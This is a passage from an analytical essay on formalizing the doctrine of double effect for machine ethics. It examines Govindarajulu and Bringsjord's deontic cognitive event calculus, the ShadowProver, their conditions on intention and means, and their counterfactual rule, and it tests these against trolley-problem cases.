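The test also assumes that the arrow in a rule points from cause to effect. Pereira and Saptawijaya read rules this way and rely on Pearl's theory for the properties of their method. But a logic program can contain loops and negations that don't behave like ordinary causes. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) works out a condition under which the causal reading is justified.

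They require that an intervention affect only what lies downstream of it. For example, if a weather sensor normally turns on a sprinkler when it is sunny, turning the sprinkler on by hand must not change the weather in the program.

Rückschloß and Weitkämper prove that abductive logic programs do so if they are stratified and contain no observations. A program's rules can be drawn as arrows from each statement in a rule's conditions to the statement the rule concludes. The program is stratified if no loop of arrows passes through a "not". Two neighbouring houses that can set each other on fire form a loop without a "not", so a stratified program can include them. The proof uses stable models, which rule out the absurd case where each house burns only because the other does.

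A loop through a "not" can make a program rule out a situation that could occur. In one of their examples, pests survive in hot weather unless a farmer applies toxin, and the farmer applies toxin if there are pests, unless he is ecological. Suppose that it is hot and the farmer is not ecological. If he applies no toxin, there are pests, so he applies it. If he applies it, there are no pests, so he has no reason to. This contradiction among the effects of hot weather leaves the program with no stable model for the situation, so the program implies that the weather cannot be hot if the farmer is not ecological.

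*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026), a second paper with the same main title, extends the result to programs with probabilities and shows how such loops can produce wrong predictions. Anna and Kilian each answer the door if they hear the bell and the other does not answer. If Anna answers, she gives the callers a bar of chocolate, and either Martina or Lukas eats it. One standard method splits the probability equally between the possible outcomes, and gives a probability of 1/2 that Anna answers. If Martina decides not to eat any chocolate, this removes an outcome in which Anna answers, and the probability drops to 5/12, as though Martina's decision had affected who came to the door. The paper's revised method gives 5/12 in both cases.

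The two bombing programs contain no loops, so they are stratified, and for such programs the stable model and the well-founded model are the same. The 2025 result therefore supports the intervention on `kic`. It does not cover Pearl's whole procedure, because Rückschloß and Weitkämper explicitly leave out counterfactuals, which combine an intervention with an observation. This omission matters much less for the bombings than for the forest fire, where the observation leaves two explanations open. In the bombings, the observation settles the only abducible, so only the intervention remains to be evaluated.

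Habib and colleagues do handle observations. They prove that their method for counterfactuals matches Pearl's models as long as each setting of the background facts leads to exactly one outcome, which is always true of programs without loops. Their proof also assumes that the program represents the causal model faithfully, and nobody can establish that `ror ← kic` is true of a particular war by proving a theorem about logic programs. If the enemy surrendered because it had run out of fuel, a program with that rule would still trace the surrender to the dead civilians.

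## How is the doctrine written in a logic of intention and obligation?

The logic programs described so far can record that P3 died, but not that somebody intended his death. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted a language that could express both kinds of fact, so they wrote the doctrine in the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). "Deontic" means concerning duty, "cognitive" refers to states of mind, and the event calculus supplies the axioms about events and their effects. Researchers had already used dialects of DCEC to model people who give in to temptation against their own principles.

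### Sorts, states and attitudes

Everything in DCEC has a sort, which is like a type in a programming language. The main sorts are agents, moments, events, action types, actions and fluents. Pushing is an action type, and a particular agent's push is an action. A fluent is a state of affairs that can hold at one time and not at another, such as "P3 is dead". The formula `Holds(dead(P3), 6)` means that P3 is dead at time 6, and `happens(action(a, α), t)` means that agent *a* performs an action of type α at time *t*. The predicates `initiates` and `terminates` link an event to the fluents it starts and stops.

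Up to this point DCEC is ordinary first-order logic. It then adds modal operators for what an agent perceives (**P**), knows (**K**), believes (**B**), desires (**D**), intends (**I**) and communicates (**S**), and one for common knowledge (**C**). Most of these operators can apply to any formula, including one with "someone" or "nobody", so DCEC can describe the bomber who believes that someone is sheltering in the factory.

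The obligation formula `O(a, t, φ, χ)` means that at time *t*, if the situation is φ, agent *a* ought to see to it that χ. Standard deontic logic, an older approach, uses a plain "it ought to be that χ", which leads to well-known contradictions. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, tying each obligation to a situation prevents the usual contradictions.

### Meaning from rules of proof

DCEC's operators get their meaning from rules of proof, which determine what may be inferred from a statement and what the statement may be inferred from. An agent who perceives something knows it, an agent who knows something also believes it, and whatever an agent knows is true. If one agent tells another something, the listener believes that the speaker believes it. DCEC uses these rules instead of possible worlds, which logicians often use to explain belief. In that approach, an agent believes something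 if it is true in every world that fits the agent's beliefs.

Other rules make the agents ideal reasoners, who know everything that follows from what they know and believe everything that follows from what they believe. People aren't like this, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defend the idealization as a better fit for organizations and other deliberate agents.

The published rules contain no rule that an agent who intends something also intends all its known consequences, and the doctrine depends on this omission. The bystander intends to turn the trolley and knows that turning it will kill P3. With such a rule, he would also intend the death, and no foreseen harm could be a side effect.

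One of the rules about intention is too strong in a different way. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2018) gives a version in which an agent who intends something later perceives it. Perceiving something implies knowing it, and only truths can be known, so whatever an agent intends comes about. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that this leaves out agents who fail to carry out their intentions. The man on the footbridge with the broken brake is such an agent, because he intended the brake to stop the trolley and it didn't. The 2017 version of the rule covers only actions, so it would allow for a case where he pulls the lever and the brake fails.

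### ShadowProver

A computer needs a theorem prover to apply these rules, and the good ones are built for first-order logic. The fastest method treats "knows" and "intends" as ordinary predicates, but this produces the contradiction about the killer and the owner of the knife. Describing the whole proof system inside first-order logic is safer but can be extremely slow.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's prover, ShadowProver, goes back and forth between the two kinds of reasoning. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, set out the procedure for a small fragment of the logic:

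1. Replace each modal statement with a single symbol that has no internal structure. This is its "shadow".
2. Give the result to an ordinary first-order prover, and stop if it finds a proof.
3. Otherwise, go back to the original statements, apply every modal rule that fits, and reason forward inside each agent's beliefs.
4. If this produces anything new, start again from step 1. If it doesn't, report failure.

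In the knife example, "*a* knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" becomes the symbol A, and "*a* knows that Moe is the killer" becomes B. The first-order prover still has the fact that Moe is the owner of the knife, but A no longer contains a name for it to replace. It therefore can't derive B from A, and the contradiction never arises.

Govindarajulu and colleagues left for future work a proof that the procedure is sound (it proves only what follows from the rules) and complete (it can prove everything that follows from them). Completeness matters more than usual here because two of the doctrine's conditions are satisfied when the prover finds no proof.

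### How a duty becomes an intention

DCEC has a rule for deriving an intention from a duty. In words, it runs:

1. The agent believes that it is in situation φ.
2. The agent believes that in φ it ought to see to it that χ.
3. In φ, the agent really ought to see to it that χ.
4. Therefore, the agent knows that it intends χ.

An agent can only know what is true, so the agent does intend χ. The rule assigns no intention to an agent who is mistaken about its duty, because line 3 is then false. It also doesn't allow for an agent who recognizes a duty and shirks it.

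In the trolley cases, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord include an axiom that the agent ought to save both P1 and P2. The agent knows that it is in the trolley situation and believes it has this duty, so it intends that neither is ever dead. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred to derive the duty from something more basic, but point out that people in the experiments are also told whom to save.

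The axiom supplies the agent's only intention and does not refer to anyone on the other track. The agent who pushes P3 therefore intends only the rescue, even though he pushes P3 in order to bring it about. On Foot's usage, people intend their means as well as their ends, but the derived intention covers only the end, so a separate condition has to cover the means.

### The four conditions

The formal definition concerns an agent *a* who performs an action α at time *t* in situation σ. Γ is the set of background axioms, which can include physics, the positions of the people and what each agent knows. H is the horizon, the last moment whose effects count. A function μ gives each fluent a value at each time, so that good fluents have positive values and bad ones negative values. `Γ ⊢ X` means that X follows from the axioms, `Γ ⊬ X` means that it doesn't, and `¬` means "not". The action complies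 with the doctrine if it meets all of these conditions:

- F1, the action is not forbidden:
  `Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))`
- F2, the net value of the action is greater than some positive number γ:
  `Γ ⊢ Σ[y = t+1 to H] ( Σ[f started by α] μ(f, y) − Σ[f stopped by α] μ(f, y) ) > γ`
- F3a, the agent intends at least one good effect. For some good fluent `g` that the action starts, or some bad fluent `b` that it stops:
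  `Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y))` or `Γ ⊢ I(a, t, ¬Holds(b, y))`
- F3b, the agent intends no bad effect. For every bad fluent `b` that the action starts, and every good fluent `g` that it stops:
  `Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y))` and `Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬Holds(g, y))`
- F4, no bad effect is a means to a good one. For every bad fluent `b` and good fluent `g`:
  `Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t1), Holds(g, t2))`

The symbol `▷` stands for "is a means to". F4 also has three parallel versions for cases where the harm or the benefit is that a fluent does not hold. The 2017 paper states a fifth condition only in words, which is that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all.

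These symbols follow the paper's preprint. The verbal descriptions are the same in the conference version, and in a few places the symbols don't match them.

F1 is the simplest mismatch. An action is forbidden if the agent ought not to do it, written `O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(...))`. F1 as printed puts `¬` in front of this formula, which gives "the action is not forbidden", and requires that the axioms do *not* prove it. An action that the axioms explicitly allow would therefore fail F1, and one that they explicitly forbid would pass if the axioms are consistent.

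There are two ways to repair the formula. Deleting the extra negation gives the lenient version, `Γ ⊬ O(...)`, in which an action passes unless the axioms imply that it is forbidden. Changing `⊬` to `⊢` gives the strict version, `Γ ⊢ ¬O(...)`, in which an action passes only if the axioms imply that it is not forbidden. The two versions differ on actions the modeller forgot to grade. If no axiom grades pushing people off footbridges, the push passes the lenient version and fails the strict one. The informal condition requires the act to be graded neutral or better, which seems closer to the strict version, but the pattern `Γ ⊬` seems closer to the lenient one.

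F3b is lenient in the same way, since it asks only that nobody can prove a bad intention from the axioms. It does, however, handle a case that defeated both kinds of logic program. Suppose we add an axiom for the bystander with the grudge:

`I(bystander, now, Holds(dead(P3), 6))`

The axioms now imply that he intends a bad effect, so F3b fails and throwing the same switch is impermissible, even with no change to the trolley or the tracks.

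Conditions that rely on the absence of a proof are hard to verify. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that first-order logic is undecidable, so no program can always determine whether a statement follows from a set of axioms. They treat this mainly as a problem of efficiency. But if a prover runs out of time while looking for a bad intention, and the user takes this to mean that there is none, the agent is cleared because the search was too hard. This is unlikely to matter with around forty axioms, but it could with a realistic description of the world.

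The verbal description of F3a also requires that F2 still hold after removing all the other good effects, but the symbols leave this out. Under this requirement, an agent can't justify a harm with benefits it didn't intend. Suppose the bystander cares only about P1 and would have let P2 die. Without P2's rescue, he has saved one person and killed one, for a net gain of zero, so he fails the requirement.

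The definition as a whole is also stated outside DCEC, because it refers to what the axioms prove. A person running the prover can establish that an action complies, but the agents modeled in the logic can't yet reason about whether it does. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want to be able to write "*a* knows that *b* knows that *c*'s action complies", but leave that for later.

### Counting the deaths

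F2, the condition on proportion, makes proportion part of permissibility, whereas in ACORDA the number of deaths affected only the choice among permissible options.

For the simulations, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set μ to −1 for a person being dead and 0 for everything else, and γ to 0.5. On the obvious calculation, acting gains 1, which exceeds γ, so the switch and the push both pass this condition.

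But the formula doesn't give this result. It adds the values of the fluents that the action starts and subtracts the values of those it stops. Throwing the switch starts the fluent of P3 being dead, which has a value of −1. It doesn't stop the fluents of P1 and P2 being dead, because an event can terminate only a state that already holds, and they were never dead. The sum therefore leaves out their rescue, the total is negative, and throwing the switch fails F2. It also fails on a stricter reading of "starts", under which throwing the switch starts only the trolley being on track 2, and P3's death comes later, when the trolley reaches P3. Both fluents that the switch directly changes have a value of 0, so the total is 0, and F2 requires more than 0.5.

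F3a has the same problem. No fluent in the simulations has a positive value, so the only possible good effect is the end of a bad fluent, and death is permanent.

Counting a prevented death requires comparing what happens if the agent acts with what happens if he doesn't. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord probably made this comparison, since they ran each scenario with and without the action and write that these runs helped them compute F2. A formula for this comparison would subtract the total value of the world without the action from the total value with it.

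Even then, the sum over moments has an odd consequence. In the simulations, the trolley moves one position per unit of time. If the agent does nothing, it reaches P1 at time 4 and P2 at time 5. If the agent throws the switch at time 3, it reaches P3 at time 6. Set the horizon at 10, and count −1 for every moment at which someone is dead:

| | Moments dead, up to time 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | P1: 7, P2: 6 | −13 |
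| Throw the switch | P3: 5 | −5 |

The gain is now 8. If we take P2 off the track, one person dies either way. Doing nothing then scores −7, and throwing the switch still scores −5. The gain is 2, so killing P3 to save P1 counts as proportionate, only because P3 stands further along the track and dies two moments later. Counting each death once avoids this result.

The threshold is also a fixed amount, not a ratio. *Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) describes γ as "some large amount", but with γ at 0.5, a net gain of one life is enough, so killing a thousand people to save a thousand and one would pass. Raising γ to 1.5 would block that, but it would also block the switch when there are only two people to save. Like ACORDA's preference rules, F2 wouldn't stop the agent from choosing P3's track over an empty one.

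### Taking the person out of the world

F4 depends on the means operator, `▷`. The event calculus cannot express that one effect is a means to another, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define the operator with a three-step thought experiment, in which they remove the things involved in the harm from the world and check whether the good effect still happens.

1. List every name in the harmful fluent. For "Jack is hungry", the list is just Jack. For "Jack is married to Mary's sister", it is Jack, Mary's sister and Mary. The symbol for this list is `⊙`.
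2. Delete every axiom that contains a name on the list. The symbol for the axioms that remain is `⊗`.
3. See whether the remaining axioms prove that the good effect does not happen. If they do, the harm was a means to it. The good effect must also come later than the harm.

The deletion removes axioms that contain a given name, so it assumes that each thing has only one name. If some axioms called P3 "the heavy man", deleting those that mention "P3" would leave other axioms about him in place. A longer version of the definition also deletes any axiom containing a name that provably refers to the same thing.

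In the switch case, the harm is `dead(P3)`, so every axiom that mentions P3 is removed, including the one that places him on track 2. Without these axioms, the trolley still turns and P1 and P2 still live, so P3's death is a side effect.

In the push case, deleting P3 removes both his position on the track and the push, because "the agent pushes P3" contains his name. The trolley then continues along track 1 and kills P1 and P2. P3's death was therefore a means, so F4 forbids the push.

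The printed formula contains another slip. It applies the test to `Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f))`, the full set of axioms minus those that *don't* mention P3, so it keeps exactly the axioms that the procedure should delete. Little would be left except facts about P3, which aren't enough to prove that the trolley kills P1 and P2, so the push would pass the test. Since the push failed when they ran it, the program presumably used the axioms in `⊗`, as the verbal description requires.

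Like Thomson's test, deletion removes the person and not just the death. This gives it an advantage over Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test in the footbridge case. Deletion forbids the push even if the collision stops the trolley and the death is a separate result, because without P3, the person pushed, there is no collision.

It also distinguishes terror bombing from tactical bombing. If there were no civilians, the terror bombing would kill nobody whose death could frighten the enemy, so the war would go on, but the tactical bombing would still destroy the military target.

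The drawback is that removing a person also removes everything else about that person. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" and give the example of someone hitting a window with a bat. Removing the things involved in the blow also removes the window, so it doesn't break. They think the definition still works in this case, although it is less intuitive.

It works less well in medicine, where the person harmed is often also the person helped. Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient a drug that relieves her pain and also shortens her life. Many people would consider her earlier death a standard example of a permissible side effect. But if we delete the patient, there is no relief, so by the reasoning about the window, her death counts as a means to that relief.

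F4 fails in the opposite way in Aquinas's case of self-defence. If we delete the attacker, the defender is safe, so the attacker's death counts as a side effect even if the defender chose to kill him as the surest way to end the attack. This killing would pass F4, although Aquinas forbade it to private citizens, and F3b would rule it out only if the intention were explicitly recorded.

The result can also depend on how the modeller writes the harm. The simulations use `dead(P3)`, which names only P3. If a modeller wrote `killed_by(P3, trolley)` instead, the deletion would remove the trolley along with P3. Nothing would then threaten P1 and P2, so they would survive without the push, and the push would pass F4.

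### The two simulations

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord put P1 at position 4 and P2 at position 5 on track 1. In the switch scenario, P3 is at position 3 on track 2. In the push scenario, the agent pushes P3 onto position 3 on track 1, just ahead of P1 and P2. The program simulates how events unfold, and ShadowProver then checks the conditions.

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Number of axioms | 39 | 38 |
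| Time to simulate doing nothing | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result of F4 | Holds | Fails |

F1, F3a and F3b held in both scenarios, and checking them took another 0.57 seconds for the two scenarios together. The scenarios differ only in F4.

They describe these as the first computational simulations of the doctrine. That claim is hard to reconcile with ACORDA, which had run six trolley cases years earlier, although it had no record of what the agent intended.

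It also turns out that the record of intentions made no difference to these two cases. The agent has the same intention in both, which the same axiom about duty produces, and it passes the same tests. What separates the push from the switch is the deletion test, which needs names and ordinary first-order reasoning but no information about anybody's mind. The operators for intention earn their place with the grudge, a case that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord didn't simulate:

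| Condition | Switch | Push | Switch, with a grudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, not forbidden | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| F2, net gain, counting each death once | 1, pass | 1, pass | 1, pass |
| F3a, intends a good effect | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| F3b, intends no bad effect | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| F4, harm not a means | Pass | Fail | Pass |

An encoding needs both F3b and F4, because leaving either out changes a verdict. The short summary of the doctrine in *Strength Factors* mentions the moral status of the act, the balance of good and bad, and the agent's intentions, but not means, so an encoding based on that summary would permit the push.

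The man with the broken brake remains a problem because F4 contains no belief operator. DCEC can describe both what he believed and what happened, but the verdict still depends on which of the two the modeller uses for the causal facts in Γ.

### Giving one's own life

Suppose nobody else is on the footbridge, and the agent can stop the trolley only by jumping in front of it. His death is a bad effect and the means by which he saves P1 and P2. If we delete him from the axioms, the trolley kills them. F4 therefore forbids the jump for the same reason it forbids the push.

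In experiments, people approve more of someone who sacrifices himself than of someone who directly harms another person for the same result. Govindarajulu and colleagues concluded that the doctrine can't account for self-sacrifice. They describe an extended version, DDE*, which adds an exception to the condition on means. An agent *a* may not use bad effects as a means "unless *a* knows that the bad effects are confined to only *a* itself".

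DDE* also makes the first two conditions depend on the agent's beliefs. The agent must believe that the action is not forbidden and that its net value is greater than γ. Someone who jumps because he reasonably but wrongly thinks he is heavy enough to stop the trolley can therefore still comply. The exception is stricter because it requires knowledge, and in DCEC an agent can know only what is true. If he is sure that nobody else will get hurt, but his body derails the trolley into a bystander, the exception doesn't cover him.

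The words "*a* itself" are harder to formalize than they look. An agent might see a man on a screen, standing on a trapdoor above the track, and press a button to drop him in front of the trolley without realizing that he himself is the man. He knows that the harm will be confined to the man on the screen, and he is that man, but this is not self-sacrifice, because he thinks he is killing somebody else. Using his name would not help either, since a person who has lost his memory might not know that the name is his.

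Philosophers call a belief about oneself as oneself *de se*. Govindarajulu and colleagues list such belief among the things a logic for ethics must be able to express. The small fragment for which they describe ShadowProver's procedure handles times, quantifiers and several kinds of attitude, but not *de se* belief.

The exception changes only the condition on means, so a sacrifice must still be proportionate. Jumping to save P1 and P2 passes because it has a net gain of one life. If P1 is alone on the track, one person dies whether or not the agent jumps. If every death is valued at −1, the net gain is 0, which is not greater than a positive γ, so DDE* forbids the agent to give his life for one other person. A modeller could permit this sacrifice by assigning the agent's own death a less negative value than a stranger's.

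## Must the agent wish the situation were different?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's verbal definition of the doctrine has a fifth condition, C5, which goes beyond F1 to F4. If an action has bad effects, the agent "would rather the situation be different" and not have to perform it. They add "That is, the action is unavoidable", as if this meant the same thing, but wanting the situation to be different is separate from having no alternative. A bystander might have no alternative to throwing the switch and not mind at all, or might hate being there and still ignore an empty third track.

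### A clause from a critic of the doctrine

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord justify C5 by citing Haig Khatchadourian's *Is the Principle of Double Effect Morally Acceptable?* (1988). The clause they cite requires the act to be "absolutely necessary" for the good end on the best evidence the agent has, with no less harmful means available, but it doesn't mention wishes. Khatchadourian applies the clause to a tactical bomber whose raid on a factory will kill ten thousand civilians. If the bomber could destroy the factory at an hour when fewer people are nearby, he must do that instead.

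This would fill a gap in the earlier models, since neither ACORDA nor F2 stops an agent from choosing P3's track over an empty one. But the clause is too strict if read literally. If there are two side tracks with one person on each, neither track is absolutely necessary for the rescue, so the agent would not be allowed to use either. Khatchadourian also considers a looser version that handles this case better, in which the agent must choose the least harmful of the actions that would achieve the end.

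Khatchadourian rejects the doctrine instead of trying to improve it. He argues that it permits needless harm without the clause, and that adding the clause makes its other conditions superfluous. The agent would then be looking for the least harmful way to reach a worthwhile end, as a consequentialist would, and it would no longer matter which effects were intended.

In *Taking Aim at the Principle of Double Effect*, the Jesuit theologian James Keenan (1988) replied that Khatchadourian had dropped the condition that the act itself must not be wrong. Keenan argued that the doctrine makes sense only alongside absolute prohibitions that don't depend on how much harm an act does. One of his examples is an ectopic pregnancy in which the embryo is growing in the fallopian tube. Removing only the embryo would do less harm than removing the tube, but the Catholic Church forbids direct abortion, so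 it permits only the removal of the tube.

A search for the least harmful option would choose the action that the Church forbids. Keenan concludes that Khatchadourian's clause "must be restricted", presumably to actions that nothing else prohibits. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord could adopt this restriction, because they keep the condition on the act itself as F1. The restriction won't persuade anyone who rejects the prohibition, and Keenan agrees that the prohibitions are the real issue.

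### A wish and a belief

In *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord divide C5 into two parts:

- C5a: the agent desires that the current situation be different.
- C5b: the agent believes that if it were in a different situation, it would not perform the action.

Neither part requires the action to be unavoidable. A bystander who ignores an empty track can satisfy both.

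The counterfactual in C5b has a different purpose from the one in Pereira and Saptawijaya's test for means. Their test depends on what would have happened to P1 and P2 if P3 had not died. C5b concerns what the agent believes he would do if he were somewhere else, so expressing it requires DCEC's belief operator.

The formal version is more specific about the "different situation". It must offer at least one action that is not forbidden, starts nothing bad and stops nothing good. Let Θ stand for the statement that the agent is in such a situation, and let α_D be the harmful action that the doctrine permits in the actual one. The symbol `↪` means "if the first were true, the second would be true". C5b is then

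`B(I, t, Θ ↪ ¬happens(action(I, α_D), t+1))`

where `I` is the agent. For the bystander, this means he believes that if he had a harmless option, he would not send the trolley toward P3.

C5a doesn't require the harmless option to save anyone, so a bystander who would rather be at home in bed, even if P1 and P2 died, has the desire it requires. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their formula "a mere first formulation of a complex mental state" and expect to refine it.

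### Keeping some of what is known

To prove a counterfactual, a computer has to reason from an assumption that is usually false. If it adds "Socrates is not mortal" to a set of facts that imply he is mortal, it gets a contradiction, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's solution is to leave out some of the facts. "If *p*, then *q*" is provable from a set of premises when some subset of them meets two conditions:

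1. The subset is consistent with *p*.
2. The subset and *p* together prove *q*.

If *p* contradicts itself, every counterfactual that begins with *p* is provable. When an agent believes a counterfactual, the subset must come from that agent's beliefs.

In one of their examples, the premises are that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. The computer can keep the first premise, drop the second and add "Socrates is not mortal". It follows that Socrates is not human, so the computer can prove "if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human".

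In the worst case, a computer has to check every subset, and 15 premises have 32,768 of them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two ways to save work. The first is to start with small subsets. Once a subset and *p* prove *q*, every larger subset containing it does too, and the computer only has to check whether the larger ones are consistent with *p*. The second is to start with large subsets. If one is consistent with *p*, so is every smaller subset within it, and the computer doesn't have to check their consistency separately. They recommend the second order for first-order logic and anything stronger, because consistency is so hard to check there.

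No program can always determine whether a set of first-order statements is consistent. The system therefore searches for a contradiction until it reaches a time limit, and treats the set as consistent if it hasn't found one. A longer limit makes mistakes less likely. But if the system misses a contradiction, it could use the inconsistent set to prove any counterfactual, including C5b. A search that is too short can therefore favour the agent, as with F3b.

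### Two opposite answers

The rule has a more basic problem, which appears even in a tiny example with no time limit. Suppose the bystander threw the switch and P1 survived. Let *p* be "the bystander leaves the switch alone" and *q* be "P1 is alive". The premises are:

- not-*p*: the bystander did not leave the switch alone.
- *q*: P1 is alive.
- *p* implies not-*q*: if the bystander leaves the switch alone, P1 is not alive.

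These premises are consistent with one another, and they have eight subsets:

| Premises kept | Consistent with *p*? | What follows when *p* is added |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Neither *q* nor not-*q* |
| *q* | Yes | *q* |
| *p* implies not-*q* | Yes | not-*q* |
| *q*, and *p* implies not-*q* | No | A contradiction |
| Any of the four subsets that include not-*p* | No | A contradiction |

The rule needs only one suitable subset, so the second row is enough to prove that if the bystander had left the switch alone, P1 would be alive, and the third row is enough to prove that P1 would not be alive. The first conclusion is absurd, and it comes from keeping the result of the rescue while leaving out the danger P1 was rescued from.

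The Socrates example has the same problem. If the computer keeps "Socrates is human" and drops "all humans are mortal", it can prove that if Socrates were not mortal, he would still be human.

This conflicts with Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's unproved claim that their system can join two counterfactuals with the same first half. For example, if someone would not have been sick had they seen a doctor, and would have been happy had they seen a doctor, then they would have been happy and not sick had they seen one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) calls this principle Agglomeration and considers it plausible. But joining the two counterfactuals about P1 gives "if the bystander had left the switch alone, P1 would be both alive and not alive". The rule can't prove this, because no subset consistent with *p* can be combined with *p* to prove a contradiction.

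Another property, for which they do give a proof, fails on the same example. The property is that if *p* would lead to *q*, and *p* would lead to *r*, then *p* and *q* together would lead to *r*. If *r* is not-*q*, the conclusion is that if the bystander had left the switch alone and P1 were alive, P1 would not be alive. In the proof, they show that the full set of premises rules out *p*, and wrongly take this to conflict with *p* being consistent with a smaller subset. The two are compatible, because with a counterfactual the full set normally does rule out *p*.

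Both properties hold when *p* is consistent with everything known, because the computer can then use all the premises each time. But then *p* is not contrary to the known facts, and no special rule is needed.

### More facts, more counterfactuals

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also prove that adding premises never removes a counterfactual, because any subset of the old premises that was enough to prove it is still in the larger set. The theorem assumes that the underlying logic also never loses conclusions when premises are added. They acknowledge elsewhere that the event calculus doesn't meet this assumption, although the argument about subsets still holds there.

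This theorem is correct, but the property it proves isn't a good one for reasoning about rescues. Suppose an investigator first learns only that the bystander threw the switch and that P1 is alive. Under the rule, the investigator can prove that P1 would have been alive anyway. The investigator then learns that the trolley had been heading for P1. A sensible person would drop the first conclusion, but under the rule the investigator must keep it and can also prove its opposite.

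David Lewis's *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals* (1981) describes two better ways to take account of the facts. One compares possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been, by how much they differ from the actual world. "If *p*, then *q*" is true if *q* holds in all the closest worlds where *p* holds. If *r* also holds in all of those worlds, then so does "*q* and *r*", so "if *p*, then *q*" and "if *p*, then *r*" can be joined into "if *p*, then *q* and *r*".

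The other method, from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, starts with a set of facts and removes just enough of them to make the rest consistent with *p*. There may be several ways of doing this, and for the counterfactual to be true, "all ways must work", as Lewis puts it. Lewis proves that the two methods are equivalent, at least when there are finitely many worlds. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's rule, by contrast, requires only one way to work.

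In the example about P1, there are two ways to remove just enough. One keeps *q*, and the other keeps "*p* implies not-*q*". They give opposite results for *q*, so neither counterfactual is true. This rules out the absurd answer, but also the correct one, that P1 would have died.

We get the correct answer only if we treat the premises unequally. We should either rank the rule about the switch above the fact that P1 is alive, or leave that fact out and work out again whether P1 is alive. Pearl's interventions do the latter by recalculating whatever depends on the change. Lewis notes that the result depends on which facts we select as premises and how we group them.

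Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject possible worlds, partly because some conceptions of them are provably inconsistent. They could still adopt a version of Kratzer's requirement, since a computer can check sets of premises without referring to worlds. If they did, their theorem about added premises would no longer hold, but the investigator could give up the mistaken conclusion.

### What the experiments tested

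Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that proving C5a took about 0.78 seconds and proving C5b took about 8.4 seconds. Both took longer than checking F4 in the switch case. They derived C5a and C5b from axioms describing situations and from common knowledge that agents should perform only actions that aren't forbidden and, outside a dilemma, will choose an action with only good effects.

The reluctance therefore comes from an assumption about agents in general, much as the agent's intention came from an axiom about duty, so requiring it is a poor test of any particular agent. Suppose we add an axiom that the bystander with the grudge believes he would kill P3 even if he had a harmless option. By the theorem about added premises, C5b is still provable. The opposite counterfactual may be provable too, but C5b doesn't check for that.

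A second experiment used 16 small problems, each with between 2 and 15 premises. Every problem included a statement *p* that the premises proved false. For each one, the researchers timed three tasks:

| Conditional | Expected result | Mean time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counterfactual, "if *p* were true, *q* would be true" | Provable | 2.496 s | 0.449–11.14 s |
| An ordinary "if" statement from *p* to a contradiction | Provable, because *p* is false | 0.169 s | 0.089–0.341 s |
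| A counterfactual from *p* to a contradiction | Not provable | 19.7 s | 1.93–120.67 s |

A true counterfactual took about 15 times as long as the ordinary "if" statement. The absurd counterfactuals took longest, mainly because the prover kept reaching its time limit.

These results show that the method is practical for small problems, but not that it gives the right answers, because the only false counterfactuals in the experiment ended in a contradiction, and the rule excludes those by design. A harder test would include "if the bystander had left the switch alone, P1 would be alive", which is false but doesn't contradict itself. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hoped to build a larger collection of examples and have several people judge them.

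### Permissibility or character?

Even if C5 were formalized perfectly, it might not belong among the conditions for a permissible act. The best argument for including it starts from the duty to avoid needless harm. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version of the doctrine says that an agent who could achieve the good effect without the bad one must do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the doctrine suggests that people who regret causing harm will try to cause less of it, and that trying to do so could become an explicit condition. It also cites Michael Walzer's argument that agents must accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce the harm they cause as a side effect.

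Khatchadourian writes that without his clause, intending only the good effects would be "a hollow, morally meaningless, gesture". An agent shows that he doesn't want the harm by refusing to cause it when there is another way.

These arguments support requiring the agent to look for alternatives, but none shows that the agent must also wish the situation were different. Suppose two bystanders both check for an empty track, find none, and throw the switch to save P1 and P2. One is horrified to be there, while the other is calm and has no desire to be anywhere else. C5 permits only the first to act, and it is hard to see why P1 and P2 should die because the second is calm.

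In *Intention and Permissibility*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes using a moral principle to decide what to do from using it afterwards to judge how someone made a decision. The wish in C5 seems to fit the second use. A bystander deciding whether to act can look for another track, but he can't make himself wish he were elsewhere. We may still learn something about his character from his calm.

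Defenders of the doctrine could object that intentions are also states of mind and already count toward permissibility. But an intention guides what the agent does. A terror bomber who learned that the civilians had left would have a reason to choose another target, because he needs their deaths. The calm bystander's lack of a wish need not change his actions. He would still throw the switch if P3 stepped off the side track.

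Wishing for a different situation also doesn't distinguish the switch from the push. The man who pushes P3 could desperately wish he had another option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about surgeons, who may regret the damage they do by amputating a limb, even though they cause it as a means to saving a life.

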